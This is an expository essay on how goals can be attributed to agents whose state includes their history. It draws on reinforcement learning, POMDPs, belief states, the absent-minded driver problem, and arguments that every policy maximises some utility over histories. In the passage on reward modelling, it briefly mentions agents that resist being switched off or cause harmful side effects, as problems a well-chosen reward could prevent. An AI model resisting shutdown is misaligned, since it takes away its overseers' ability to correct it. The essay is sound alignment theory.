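# Goal attribution when an agent's state includes its whole history

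## What are states, histories and goals?

Attributing a goal to a system means describing its behaviour as the pursuit of something, given what the system can know. People attribute goals to one another, biologists to animals, and engineers to thermostats and programs that learn. The description is useful when it predicts what the system will do in untried circumstances. Abel and Ho (2026) give an example from animal psychology in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. Experimenters briefly train a rat to run to water in a maze, then move the water. Psychologists take it as evidence of a goal if the rat stops running to the old place, but if it keeps going there, the running looks more like a habit.

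What a system can know depends on whether we count its state as its current input, the memory it carries, or everything that has ever happened to it. This choice can determine whether a machine looks purposeful. For example, a small food-collecting machine might turn left at a T-shaped junction on about half of its runs and right on the rest, in no apparent order, even though the junction looks the same every time. The turns will look random to someone who records only what is in front of the machine when it turns. Someone who also records a light that the machine passed at the entrance, fifty steps earlier, will find that the light predicted every turn and that every turn led to food.

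*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot has agency depends on the frame of reference. The frame includes a boundary between the system and its surroundings and a principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones. Without such a principle, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's test is whether it is useful to take what he calls the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

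### The cue maze

In a standard laboratory task, a cue at the entrance to a corridor shows left or right, each with probability one half. The agent walks down the corridor, where it can no longer see the cue and every stretch looks the same, until it reaches a junction with an arm on each side. The food is in the arm that the cue indicated.

Two agents enter this maze. The *seeker* turns to the cued side, and the *left-turner* always turns left. After a left cue, both walk to the junction, turn left and find the food, so nobody could tell them apart. After a right cue, only the seeker finds the food.

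The T-maze came to computer science from neuroscience. *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) used it to test whether a recurrent neural network, one that takes its own earlier activity as input, could connect events far apart in time. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) simplified the task to test only memory. At the first step, the agent sees which arm is correct. It then receives a small penalty whenever it delays in the corridor, and a reward of 1 for ending in the correct arm. The best policy with memory earns 1.0 on average, while the best policy that reacts only to the current observation has to guess and earns 0.5. In the experiments, agents built on transformers (the architecture behind most language models) still solved the maze when the cue was 1,500 steps in the past, while agents built on Bakker's type of network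 began to fail at 250.

### Observations, states and policies

The vocabulary for such tasks comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent receives an *observation* $o_t$ and takes an *action* $a_t$. The *history* up to that moment is the full sequence

$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

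On a run to the right, the seeker's history begins with the right cue, followed by a step forward, a view of bare corridor, another step forward, and so on up to the junction.

A *state* is the information that a description treats as sufficient for what happens next. The word always needs a qualifier, because environments and agents both have states. In the maze the *environment state* $s_t$ is a pair: which arm holds the food, and where the agent stands. Given that pair and the agent's action, nothing further about the past improves a prediction of the next step. This is the *Markov property*:

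$$P(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1} \mid s_{1:t}, o_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) = P(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* presents the Markov property as a restriction on the state, not on the process. Whoever chooses the state must include in it every aspect of the past that affects the future. A single observation from the maze does not meet this requirement. Given only a view of the junction and a left turn, the chance of food is one half, but it rises to one if we also know that the cue fifty steps earlier pointed left.

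A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a task in which the agent sees the environment's state directly. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it as a tuple $(S, A, T, R)$: a set of states, a set of actions, a function $T(s,a,s')$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. A partially observable MDP, or *POMDP*, adds a set $\Omega$ of possible observations and a function $O(s',a,o)$ for the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to $s'$. The cue maze is a POMDP. Adding a display to every cell that showed the cue and the cell's number would make it an MDP, even if the walls and food stayed the same.

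A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each possible input. In the most general case, the input is the history, and the policy is written $\pi(a \mid h_t)$. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines an agent as such a function. At the junction, the left-turner's policy is $\pi(\text{left} \mid h_t) = 1$ for every history. The seeker's probability of turning left is 1 if $o_1$ was the left cue and 0 if it was the right cue.

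No physical machine can store a history that grows without end. It carries an *agent state* $z_t$, such as a memory, and acts on that. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, describe the process with two equations:

$$z_{t+1} = \phi(z_t, o_{t+1}, a_t), \qquad a_t = \pi_t(z_t).$$

The agent computes its new agent state from the old one, its last action and the newest observation, and its next action depends only on the agent state. The seeker's agent state has to contain the cue and the latest observation, while the left-turner's only has to contain the latest observation.

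We can also define an agent's states by its behaviour. Langdon, Song and Niv (2019), in *Uncovering the 'state'*, a review of work on animal and human learning, count two histories as the same state if the agent would respond to any further events with the same actions. By this definition, the seeker is in one of two states halfway down the corridor, depending on the cue, while the left-turner is in the same state either way. The difference is one bit, which experimenters can find inside a trained network. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026), the networks that learned to copy a cue-following expert in a similar maze carried at least one bit about a two-way cue through the whole corridor, and none after the junction. Most carried exactly one bit, and a few carried up to half a bit more than the task required.

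### Rewards and utilities

Reinforcement learning represents a goal by numbers. A *reward* $r_t$ is a number that the agent receives at each step, and the performance of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t\Big],$$

where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. An *optimal policy* $\pi^*$ is one that no other policy beats: $\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi J(\pi)$. The reward hypothesis, which Sutton proposed, holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes fits this mould.

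If the reward is 1 for food and 0 for everything else, without discounting, the seeker scores 1 and the left-turner scores ½. Any agent that uses only the view at the junction also scores ½, because if it turns left with probability $p$, it finds food with probability $\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12(1-p) = \tfrac12$, whatever $p$ is. So no agent without a record of the cue can do better than the left-turner in this maze.

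A *utility function* assigns a value to a whole outcome, whereas rewards arrive piece by piece. The outcome may be a final state or, as in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), an entire history, with $u : H \to [0,1]$. The absolute size of the numbers has no meaning. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) builds on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that if preferences between gambles obey four axioms of rationality, some utility function represents them, and it is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. The T-maze in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) gives a reward of 4 for the correct arm and −0.1 for the wrong one. On that scale the seeker averages 4 and the left-turner 1.95, but the goal is the same as with rewards of 1 and 0.

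### Three meanings of "putting the history into the state"

Putting an agent's history into its state can mean giving the policy more history as input, letting the goal refer to more history, or moving the line between agent and environment. Each of these changes can be made without the others, and they have different effects on which goals one can reasonably attribute to the agent.

The first change is to the policy's input, where $\pi(a \mid o_t)$ becomes $\pi(a \mid h_t)$. The agent can then respond differently to situations that look alike, as the seeker does at the junction, but it doesn't have to. Ni and colleagues distinguish a policy's context length, the stretch of recent history it receives, from its memory length, the stretch its actions depend on. If the left-turner receives a complete record of its run, its context length becomes the whole run, but its memory length is still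 one observation.

Differences in memory can change behaviour considerably even when the task stays the same. In the maze in *More Than Irrational* (2025), a simulated agent must go and look at an object to learn which arm is correct. With perfect memory, it looks once and walks straight to the correct arm. With a 40% chance of losing the memory, it learns to look for longer, and with a 70% chance, it learns to go back and check. With no memory, it skips the object and guesses. Someone who watched only this last agent might doubt that it was trying to reach the correct arm.

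A goal can refer to more history without changing the policy's input. The *domain of the goal* is the set of things to which a utility or reward function assigns values. These may be final states, sequences of states, histories of observations, or histories of observations and actions together. "End up with the food" is a goal over final states. "Turn to the side that the cue showed" is a goal over histories, because scoring a run requires knowing what the agent saw at the entrance. The seeker is optimal for both goals, which require different actions only if someone moves the food after the cue has gone out of sight.

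How well the left-turner pursues a goal also depends on the goal's domain. If the goal can mention only whether the run ended with food, the left-turner is a mediocre forager. It does perfectly if the goal can mention the final position, because the goal can then be to end in the left arm. When the domain includes whole histories of observations and actions, one can always construct a trivial goal from the system's behaviour that fits whatever it does.

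The same choice arises for rewards. A *Markov reward* depends only on the agent's latest experience. Bowling and colleagues point out that any utility over histories yields a reward of a more general kind, if one pays the agent the change in utility at each step:

$$r(\tau; h) = u(h \cdot \tau) - u(h),$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $\tau$ is the newest observation and action. To work out the payment one generally needs all of $h$. A Markov reward can do the job only if the preferences obey a further axiom about how values combine over time. In the maze, a reward for matching the cue requires somebody to remember the cue until the agent turns, but that somebody is whoever computes the reward. The agent itself may have no memory at all.

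Whether an agent has a memory can depend on where we draw the *agent boundary*. Suppose the seeker has no internal memory but carries a slip of paper, writes the cue on it at the entrance and reads it at the junction. If the boundary includes both the machine and the slip, the agent remembers the cue. If it includes only the machine, the slip is part of the environment, and the agent has no memory and simply reacts to what is in front of it, such as the word "left" or "right" on the slip at the junction. The machine makes the same movements under both descriptions. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) study such traces, including folded page corners and trails of breadcrumbs, and prove that they can reduce the information an agent needs to represent its history.

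Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. By this rule, a robot's motors and sensors usually belong to the environment, and so do an animal's muscles. The rule is less helpful with the slip, which the machine can write on but a passer-by could also alter. Sutton and Barto also allow different boundaries between agent and environment for different purposes. In an exercise, they ask whether a driver's actions are muscle twitches, movements of the wheel and pedals, torques at the tyres, or choices of where to go, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer. Software raises the same difficulty. Abel and colleagues note that one can draw the boundary around a whole neural network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers, and that this choice can affect which policy counts as optimal.

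## Does giving an agent its whole history change its goal?

Suppose an agent's input grows from its latest observation to everything it has seen and done, while the food's location and the reward stay the same. In Kaelbling and colleagues' account of a POMDP, the agent is still trying to collect as much discounted reward as possible, just as in an MDP, but the larger input changes how well it can do. An agent that maps only its latest observation to an action has to act the same way in every place that looks the same, and in practice it tends to get stuck in loops. Some randomness helps because the agent then sometimes does the right thing in each of those places, but it needs a memory to act really well.

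### Histories as states

Using histories as the states turns any POMDP into an MDP. *Converting POMDPs into MDPs Using History Representation* (Nguyen, 2021) describes the conversion for any adequate summary of the history. The conversion takes three steps when the summary is the whole history.

First, for each history $h$, work out the probability $b_h(s)$ that the environment is now in state $s$. Second, use these probabilities to predict the next observation after each action:

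$$P(o' \mid h, a) = \sum_s b_h(s) \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, O(s',a,o').$$

The next state of the new MDP is the old history with $a$ and $o'$ added at the end, so this formula also gives the transition probabilities. Third, average the original reward over the environment states that the agent might be in:

$$\bar R(h,a) = \sum_s b_h(s)\, R(s,a).$$

In the cue maze, if a history begins with the left cue and ends at the junction, the food is certainly on the left, so $\bar R$ is 1 for turning left and 0 for turning right.

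The new process has the Markov property because its state already contains everything the agent has seen and done, so no further fact of that kind could improve a prediction. This is what it means to call the history a *sufficient statistic*. An onlooker who watched the experimenters hide the food knows something the history doesn't contain, but no policy can respond to information the agent never received.

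The third step doesn't change how policies are ranked, even though the reward function used to take environment states and now takes histories. Kaelbling and colleagues discuss a similar change in their own version, where the agent seems to earn reward just for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the beliefs come from a correct model of the environment, so the average reward over them is the reward the agent will really get in expectation. Every policy therefore keeps the same expected total $J(\pi)$. The conversion also can't produce every reward over histories. Two histories that give the same probabilities $b_h$ must have the same $\bar R$ for each action, so a reward for having hesitated at the third step, for example, could not arise this way from a reward for food.

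The conversion greatly increases the number of states. With four actions and four possible observations, each step can multiply the number of histories by sixteen. In one unbroken life no history occurs twice, so an observer who treats the whole history as the state never sees the agent in the same state twice and can't check whether it would repeat its choice.

### The belief state

Much of a history makes no difference to what the agent should expect. Kaelbling and colleagues compress it into a *belief state* $b$, which is the list of probabilities $b(s)$ for all environment states. The agent doesn't have to keep the history in order to maintain this list. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief from the old one:

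$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)}{P(o \mid a, b)}.$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before taking the observation into account. The factor $O$ gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Their example is a row of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent is equally likely to start on any of those three. An attempt to step east succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves the agent west. If a wall is in the way, the agent stays put. After one attempt to step east without seeing the goal, the agent's probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second, they are about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Every square the agent has seen looks the same, but it can infer from its own actions that it is probably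 at the eastern end.

Suppose the entrance to the cue maze instead shows two independent cues, each correct 80% of the time. Two left cues raise the probability that the food is on the left to $0.64/(0.64+0.04) \approx 0.94$. One left cue and one right cue, in either order, leave it at ½. The two orders are different histories, but they lead to the same belief, so the belief state discards the order and the agent loses nothing by forgetting it.

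The belief state also shows exactly what memory contributes in the maze. If the agent believes with probability $b$ that the food is on the left, turning left succeeds with probability $b$ and turning right with probability $1-b$. The best it can do is

$$V(b) = \max(b,\, 1-b).$$

Without a record of the cue, $b$ and $V$ are both ½ at the junction. With a record of the original, reliable cue, $b$ is 0 or 1 and $V$ is 1. The function $V$, which expresses the goal, is the same in both cases, and only the agent's position on the curve changes, from the bottom to one of the ends.

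### The smallest adequate state

A belief state needs one number for every environment state, and Nguyen points out that this is too many for large environments. It can also contain irrelevant distinctions. If a panel in the maze hid a wall whose colour never affected anything, a full belief state would still include a probability for each colour.

A field called computational mechanics starts from the predictions themselves. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, count two pasts as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for everything that may follow:

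$$h \sim h' \iff P(\text{future} \mid h) = P(\text{future} \mid h').$$

Each class of equivalent pasts is a *causal state*. No other way of grouping pasts predicts the future better, and any grouping that predicts equally well stores at least as much information.

One of their examples is a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. After an even number of 1s, either symbol may come next with equal probability, but after an odd number the next symbol has to be a 1. Finding out which case applies can require looking back arbitrarily far for the last 0, so no fixed window of recent symbols is enough. But there are only two causal states, "even so far" and "odd so far", so a system can depend on its distant past and still need very little memory.

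The future of an agent or an environment also depends on its inputs. Barnett and Crutchfield extend the construction to processes that turn inputs into outputs and call the result an *ε-transducer*. It groups histories that give the same output probabilities for every possible sequence of future inputs. Whether the history includes the system's own outputs can matter. They describe a device that counts the 1s it has received since the last 0, copies its next input if the count is even, and flips it if the count is odd. An observer who sees only the inputs may have to go back indefinitely to predict what the device will do. If the observer also sees the outputs, the last input and output are enough, because the count is odd only when the device has just received a 1 and put out a 1.

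The Myhill–Nerode theorem is a similar result in the theory of finite automata. Two input strings are in the same class if no continuation would make the machine accept one and reject the other. The smallest deterministic machine that accepts the same strings has exactly one state for each class. For example, a machine that accepts strings with an even number of 1s needs only two states, however long the strings are.

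In the maze, we can group histories from the environment's side of the boundary or from the agent's. From the environment's side, a left cue and a right cue always belong to different classes, because the same turn will have different results after each. This grouping shows what an agent would have to remember to find the food reliably. Langdon and colleagues group histories from the agent's side, which separates the two cues for the seeker but not for the left-turner. Their grouping shows what a particular agent does remember.

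An agent's state can be its whole history, the smallest adequate summary of it, or many things in between. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Hutter, 2009) studies maps from histories to states that merge histories the agent doesn't need to tell apart. The state can be the current board in chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the positions of objects at two successive moments in classical physics, or the counts of each outcome in repeated trials with unknown odds. The whole history always works too, but Hutter considers it not very useful because an agent could hardly learn how the environment responds to each separate history. Any state that preserves the distinctions needed to predict observations and rewards allows the same best score. An agent that carries a full recording of its run through the maze can make the same turns as one that carries a single bit, so there is no reason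 to attribute a different goal to it.

### The absent-minded driver

The reverse experiment holds the goal fixed and removes memory. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home on the motorway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night in a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

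A driver who could count would continue once, exit, and get 4. This driver can't follow that plan, because he has to treat both exits alike. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by choosing at random each time. If he continues with probability $p$, his expected payoff is

$$(1-p)\cdot 0 + p(1-p)\cdot 4 + p^2 \cdot 1 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives 1.25. The maximum is at $p = 2/3$, with a value of 4/3.

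This driver is doing the best he can to get home, given what he can remember. Yet over many trips he ends up in the disastrous area a third of the time, at home two ninths, and in the motel four ninths. Someone who inferred his goal from where he usually ends up, without knowing what he could remember, would conclude that he likes the motel best and home least.

The randomness helps because the driver confuses two points on the same journey, which Piccione and Rubinstein call *absentmindedness*. They prove that without absentmindedness, some plan with no randomness is always at least as good as any random plan, a result they credit to Isbell. In the cue maze, a memoryless agent confuses two junctions from different runs, so tossing a coin doesn't help it.

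Piccione and Rubinstein also find a paradox in the example. Suppose the driver has planned to continue with probability $p = 2/3$. At an exit, he may reason that he reaches the second exit only two thirds as often as the first, so the probability that this is the first is $1/(1+2/3) = 0.6$. If he now chooses a new $p$ to maximise his expected payoff given that belief, he chooses 1/3. He wants to abandon the plan although his preferences are the same and he has learned nothing he didn't expect. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the bar and at the exit differ but, when analysed carefully, are not inconsistent. Neither side explains the case by a change of goal, since the payoffs are the same throughout. So if a forgetful agent did depart from its own plan, that alone would not be evidence that its goal had changed.

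### Beliefs that update without a memory

Describing the driver as having beliefs as well as a goal raises a further difficulty. We expect an agent's beliefs to follow from its earlier beliefs and what it has observed since. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask when an observer can attribute such beliefs to a system from its inputs and outputs alone.

They represent an attributed mental state as an imagined environment $\varepsilon$, which need not resemble the real one. It includes a success signal that the agent can't see. The attributed goal is to make success happen at least once, and the attribution is permissible if no other policy has a higher chance of doing so in $\varepsilon$. After the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o$, the observer updates the imagined environment by a rule that they call *value-laden filtering*:

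$$P_{\varepsilon'}(\text{future}) = P_{\varepsilon}(\text{future} \mid a,\, o,\, \text{no success on this step}).$$

This is Bayes' rule with an extra condition. The observer has to assume that the agent has not yet succeeded, even though the agent can't tell whether it has and may have succeeded already.

McGregor and colleagues explain the condition with an example. On the first step, the agent either succeeds and enters environment X, or fails and enters environment Y, and it can't tell which. Only action A succeeds in X, and only action B succeeds in Y. Suppose the agent enters X nine times in ten. Ordinary updating would favour A, because the agent is probably in X. But if it is in X, it has already succeeded, and a second success is worth nothing. If the right action always works, an agent that chooses B succeeds at least once on every run, while one that chooses A fails on every run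 that leads to Y. The best agent therefore acts as if it were in Y.

The rule always works for agents with unlimited memory. If a policy is optimal for $\varepsilon$, then the rest of the policy after $a$ and $o$ is optimal for $\varepsilon'$. The proof resembles Bellman's principle in dynamic programming, which states that every later part of an optimal plan is itself optimal. If a better continuation existed, switching to it would improve the whole policy, so the original would not have been optimal.

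For limited agents, the argument requires that an agent with the same limits could follow the combined policy. McGregor and colleagues call a class of policies *closed under trajectory splicing* if, for any two policies in the class and any sequence of inputs and outputs, the class also contains the policy that follows the first but, after that sequence, continues as the second would have. They prove that value-laden filtering works in every class with this property, though the property isn't necessary. The class of memoryless policies lacks it, because an agent has to remember a sequence to change its behaviour after it.

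Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), applies this to a simplified driver, who passes an endless row of identical exits and succeeds only by taking the second. If he continues past each exit with probability $p$, he succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$, so he does best by continuing half the time. Once he has passed the first exit, he should exit at once in the updated environment, but he still exits only half the time. A memoryless driver who exits 99% of the time would do better from here on, so the driver who was optimal for the original problem is not optimal for the updated one, even among drivers with no memory.

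The first of the two papers concludes that nobody can attribute to this driver a mental state that updates by the rule. Taken literally, that is too strong. If we attribute to him an imagined environment where success is impossible, every policy is optimal at every step, and the rule leaves that environment unchanged. The companion paper correctly makes the narrower claim that the beliefs and goal described by the driver's own problem do not update consistently.

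The problem can also arise without coin-tossing like the driver's. In the companion paper's second example, the best policy involves no chance. In a small version of it, an agent with two memory states has to make a special opening move and then keep repeating whichever of two signals it received last. Since one memory state has to produce the opening move, the agent can repeat only one of the signals reliably. Once it has made that move, a policy that used both states almost entirely for repeating signals would do better, so the agent is no longer the best two-state agent for the remaining task. This conflict comes from the shortage of memory, and a third state would remove it. A longer usable history makes it easier to attribute one goal and one developing set of beliefs to the agent over time.

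### More input with the same list of goals

An agent with enough input has many more ways to behave, so it may still seem able to fit any description. We can test this in the original cue maze by allowing only two goals, finding the food and avoiding it.

If agents see only the junction, every policy finds the food half the time and avoids it half the time. All policies are therefore equally good for either goal, so attributing one of these goals to an agent doesn't help us predict how it will turn. Once the agent's input includes the cue, it has four deterministic policies: follow the cue, do the opposite, always go left, or always go right. Only the first is optimal for finding the food, and only the second for avoiding it. With this extra history, attributing either goal helps us predict how the agent will turn.

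Adding irrelevant history makes the attribution more demanding. Suppose the agent also sees two lights that have nothing to do with the food. It can now receive eight combinations of signals and has 256 deterministic ways to respond to them. Only one of these, following the cue and ignoring the lights, always finds the food, so the share of behaviours that fit the goal has fallen from one in four to one in 256.

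The result depends on whether the input can affect what the agent does. If the left-turner receives the cue and could use it, its score of one half is evidence that it is not trying to find the food. If the cue is gone from its memory by the time it reaches the junction, the same score is not evidence either way, because no agent with that limitation could have done better. A recording stored in the machine should not count against the agent if it is never available to the agent's decision-making.

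The test also depends on a fixed list of goals. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is the uniquely best one for some task, so an observer who may invent a new task for each of the 256 behaviours can make all of them look purposeful.

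## Why does every behaviour fit some goal defined over whole histories?

If goals may refer to whole histories, then any system at all, including a stone lying in a field, is the perfect pursuer of some goal. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Any utility function over whole histories counts as a goal.
2. Whatever a system's policy is, some utility function over histories makes that policy optimal.
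3. A system has a goal if its policy is optimal for that goal.

It follows that every system has a goal, so we learn nothing about a system by hearing that it has one.

Goals are defined over whole histories because ordinary goals can depend on past events. Whether someone has kept a promise depends on what she promised, and whether a chess player won fairly depends on more than the final position. In Bowling and colleagues' formal version of the reward hypothesis, a goal is a preference between probability distributions over finite histories. The goal ranks the histories, and the environment limits which of them an agent can bring about. The definition doesn't limit how strange the ranking can be.

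### Paying a policy to be itself

*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Rohin Shah, 2018) gives a simple method for finding a utility function that fits any policy. Shah was responding to an argument about advanced AI. Anyone who violates the rules of expected utility theory can end up worse off than necessary, for example by paying for a series of trades that leaves them with what they already had. A very capable AI would presumably not make such mistakes in ways we could spot, so it should look to us like an expected utility maximiser, which many people think is dangerous.

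Shah's reply is that everything looks like a maximiser of expected utility. Take any policy $\pi$ that always chooses a definite action $\pi(h)$ after history $h$, and at each step let

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent collects 1 at every step by doing what it would have done anyway.

This works if runs go on forever, but a comment on the post pointed out that it can fail if the agent's actions affect how long a run lasts. Suppose a run through the cue maze ends when the agent enters an arm, and the corridor is $n$ steps long. The left-turner gets $n$ for walking and 1 for turning left, for a total of $n+1$. An agent that takes one step back from the junction gets nothing for that step, but then gets 1 for walking forward again and 1 for turning left, for a total of $n+2$. Each time it repeats the detour, it gains another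 1, so an agent that paces in front of the junction before turning left scores higher than the left-turner under a utility function designed to fit the left-turner.

The remedy is to stop paying for good after the first departure from the policy:

$$u_\pi(h_t,a_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_k = \pi(h_k) \text{ for every } k \le t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To prove that $\pi$ is now optimal, let $\pi'$ be any other policy, and let $D_t$ be the event that $\pi'$ first departs from $\pi$ at step $t$. Until then, both policies produce the same histories with the same probabilities and collect the same utility. At step $t$, $\pi$ collects at least another $\gamma^{\,t-1}$, while $\pi'$ collects nothing then or later. So if either $\gamma<1$ or runs have a maximum length, which keeps the totals finite,

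$$J(\pi) - J(\pi') \;\ge\; \sum_t \gamma^{\,t-1} P(D_t) \;\ge\; 0.$$

No policy beats $\pi$, and any policy with some chance of departing from it does strictly worse. The proof uses no facts about the environment or about what $\pi$ does.

With this utility function and no discounting, the left-turner scores $n+1$ after either cue. The seeker scores $n+1$ after a left cue but only $n$ after a right cue, so it now averages $n+\tfrac12$, less than the left-turner, even though it always finds the food. The agent that paces up and down scores $n$, however long it keeps going.

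We can't use this goal to predict anything. To know which turn would satisfy it at a junction with a third arm, we first have to know what the left-turner would do there, which is what we hoped to predict from the goal.

The corrected version is older than Shah's post, which cites it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) used it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* to argue that the right reward function could in principle prevent a list of known problems, such as harmful side effects and agents that resist being switched off. Let $H$ be the set of histories in which the agent avoids all of these problems, and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is in $H$. If $H$ instead contains only the histories in which the agent has followed $\pi$ throughout, this is the same construction as $u_\pi$. Leike and colleagues add that in practice it also matters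 whether a reward model can represent such a function and learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

Shah applies his recipe to a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated table of responses. None of them seems to pursue a goal, but each maximises some utility function, and there is no particular way to exploit any of them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't exclude them either. Most of its axioms are about gambles, and an observer who watches one history unfold, knowing what each action would lead to, sees no gambles. The remaining requirement is that preferences be transitive, and we can always satisfy it by ranking the history that happened above all others.

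### Why only deterministic policies are uniquely optimal

Shah's recipe leaves the environment as it is, while McGregor and colleagues let the observer choose an imagined one. They prove that every deterministic policy is uniquely best for some task. Attributing that task to an agent therefore determines its behaviour completely, which would not follow if the policy were merely one of several optimal ones. They also prove the converse, that among agents without memory limits, only deterministic policies can be uniquely best.

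For a deterministic policy $\pi$, one can construct a testing environment that shows observations at random. As long as the agent has acted exactly as $\pi$ would, it succeeds at each step with probability ¾. After a single departure, it can never succeed again. The chance that an agent following $\pi$ has still not succeeded after $t$ steps is $(1/4)^t$, so it succeeds at least once with probability 1. Any other policy has some chance of departing from $\pi$ before its first success, so it succeeds with probability less than 1.

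The number ¾ is arbitrary, but two features of the testing environment are essential. Every observation has to be possible at every step, because otherwise two policies could do equally well while differing only in their response to an observation that never comes. The agent must also never be certain that it has succeeded, because its later actions would then make no difference to its success.

Policies that involve chance fail the test because their results are averages. An agent that turns left with probability $p$ at the junction is a mixture of an agent that always turns left and one that always turns right. If these two succeed with probabilities $S_L$ and $S_R$, the mixture succeeds with probability

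$$p\,S_L + (1-p)\,S_R,$$

which can't be higher than both. At least one of the two agents therefore does as well as the mixture, so the mixture is never the only optimal policy. McGregor and colleagues show that one can split up any random policy in this way, at a point where it leaves something to chance.

A random policy can still be one of several optimal policies. If the reward is 1 for every action that the policy sometimes takes, an agent that tosses a coin at the junction is optimal, but so are the agents that always turn left or always turn right. The goal doesn't explain the odds, which distinguish the coin-tosser from the other two. We could instead say that the coin-tosser prefers the even chance itself to either certain result. That preference would be a goal in Bowling and colleagues' broad sense, but it violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so no utility function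 represents it.

The absent-minded driver, who has to take the second exit, shows why the restriction on memory matters. His uniquely best memoryless policy is to toss a fair coin at every exit. This isn't a mixture of always exiting and always continuing, because a driver who tossed one coin before setting off and stuck to the result would never take the second exit. To continue at the first exit and leave at the second, he would have to remember where he was.

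McGregor and colleagues describe their theorem as, in a sense, a no-go theorem, because it shows that we can't detect an agent by observing that its behaviour is optimal for some task. A stone and a table of random responses are both deterministic, so each is uniquely optimal for some task. McGregor and colleagues suspect that we will rarely explain a real agent's behaviour by attributing to it the belief that it must act exactly as it does or fail. They also acknowledge that their framework leaves out Dennett's point that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others.

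### A tree in which no two paths meet

Trivial goals are so easy to construct because a history never comes up twice. If we draw the cue maze with a dot for each environment state and an arrow for each possible move, the agent can go back and forth between two dots repeatedly and reach the same dot by many routes. If we instead draw a dot for each history, we get a tree, in which every dot except the first has exactly one predecessor, found by deleting the last action and observation. No path returns to an earlier dot, because histories only get longer. Paths that split never meet again, because each history contains the whole route that led to it.

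Suppose an agent steps forward from a cell in the corridor on its first visit and steps back on its second. If rewards depend only on the environment state and the move, and there is no deadline, both moves can be optimal only if they are equally good. In the tree of histories, the two visits are different states, so each move can be the only optimal one. A goal over histories can reward any sequence of moves without contradiction because the agent never returns to the same state.

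Without repeated states, an observer can't generalise either. Even if the left-turner has turned left at the junction a thousand times, its next visit is a new state, and a utility function over histories can assign that state any value. The thousand left turns are therefore no evidence about what the agent will do. To use them as evidence, the observer has to decide that some differences between histories don't matter, which amounts to restricting the domain of the goal.

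The tree also causes problems for the idea that a system has a goal if it reaches the same result from many starting points. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of configurations, its *basin of attraction*, towards a small set of target configurations, even if disturbed along the way. One example is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with their materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a few walls during the night, the team replaces them and still finishes the house. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because if we move one by a few inches, they will probably come to rest in quite different places.

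Flint's simplest example is a program that computes the square root of 2. It starts with a guess $x$ and repeatedly adjusts it to make $(x^2-2)^2$ smaller. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program can still reach $\sqrt2$. The basin is far larger than the target, but Flint overstates its size by including every number the computer can store. From a negative guess near zero the program goes to $-\sqrt2$, at exactly 0 it stops at once, and from a very large guess it overshoots further and further.

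*Defining optimization* describes a triviality problem like Shah's for definitions of this kind. After any sequence of events, one could claim that the system had been optimising for the exact outcome. Flint's definition handles this well. The final arrangement of the billiard balls wasn't a target, because the balls would have ended up elsewhere if we had nudged one of them.

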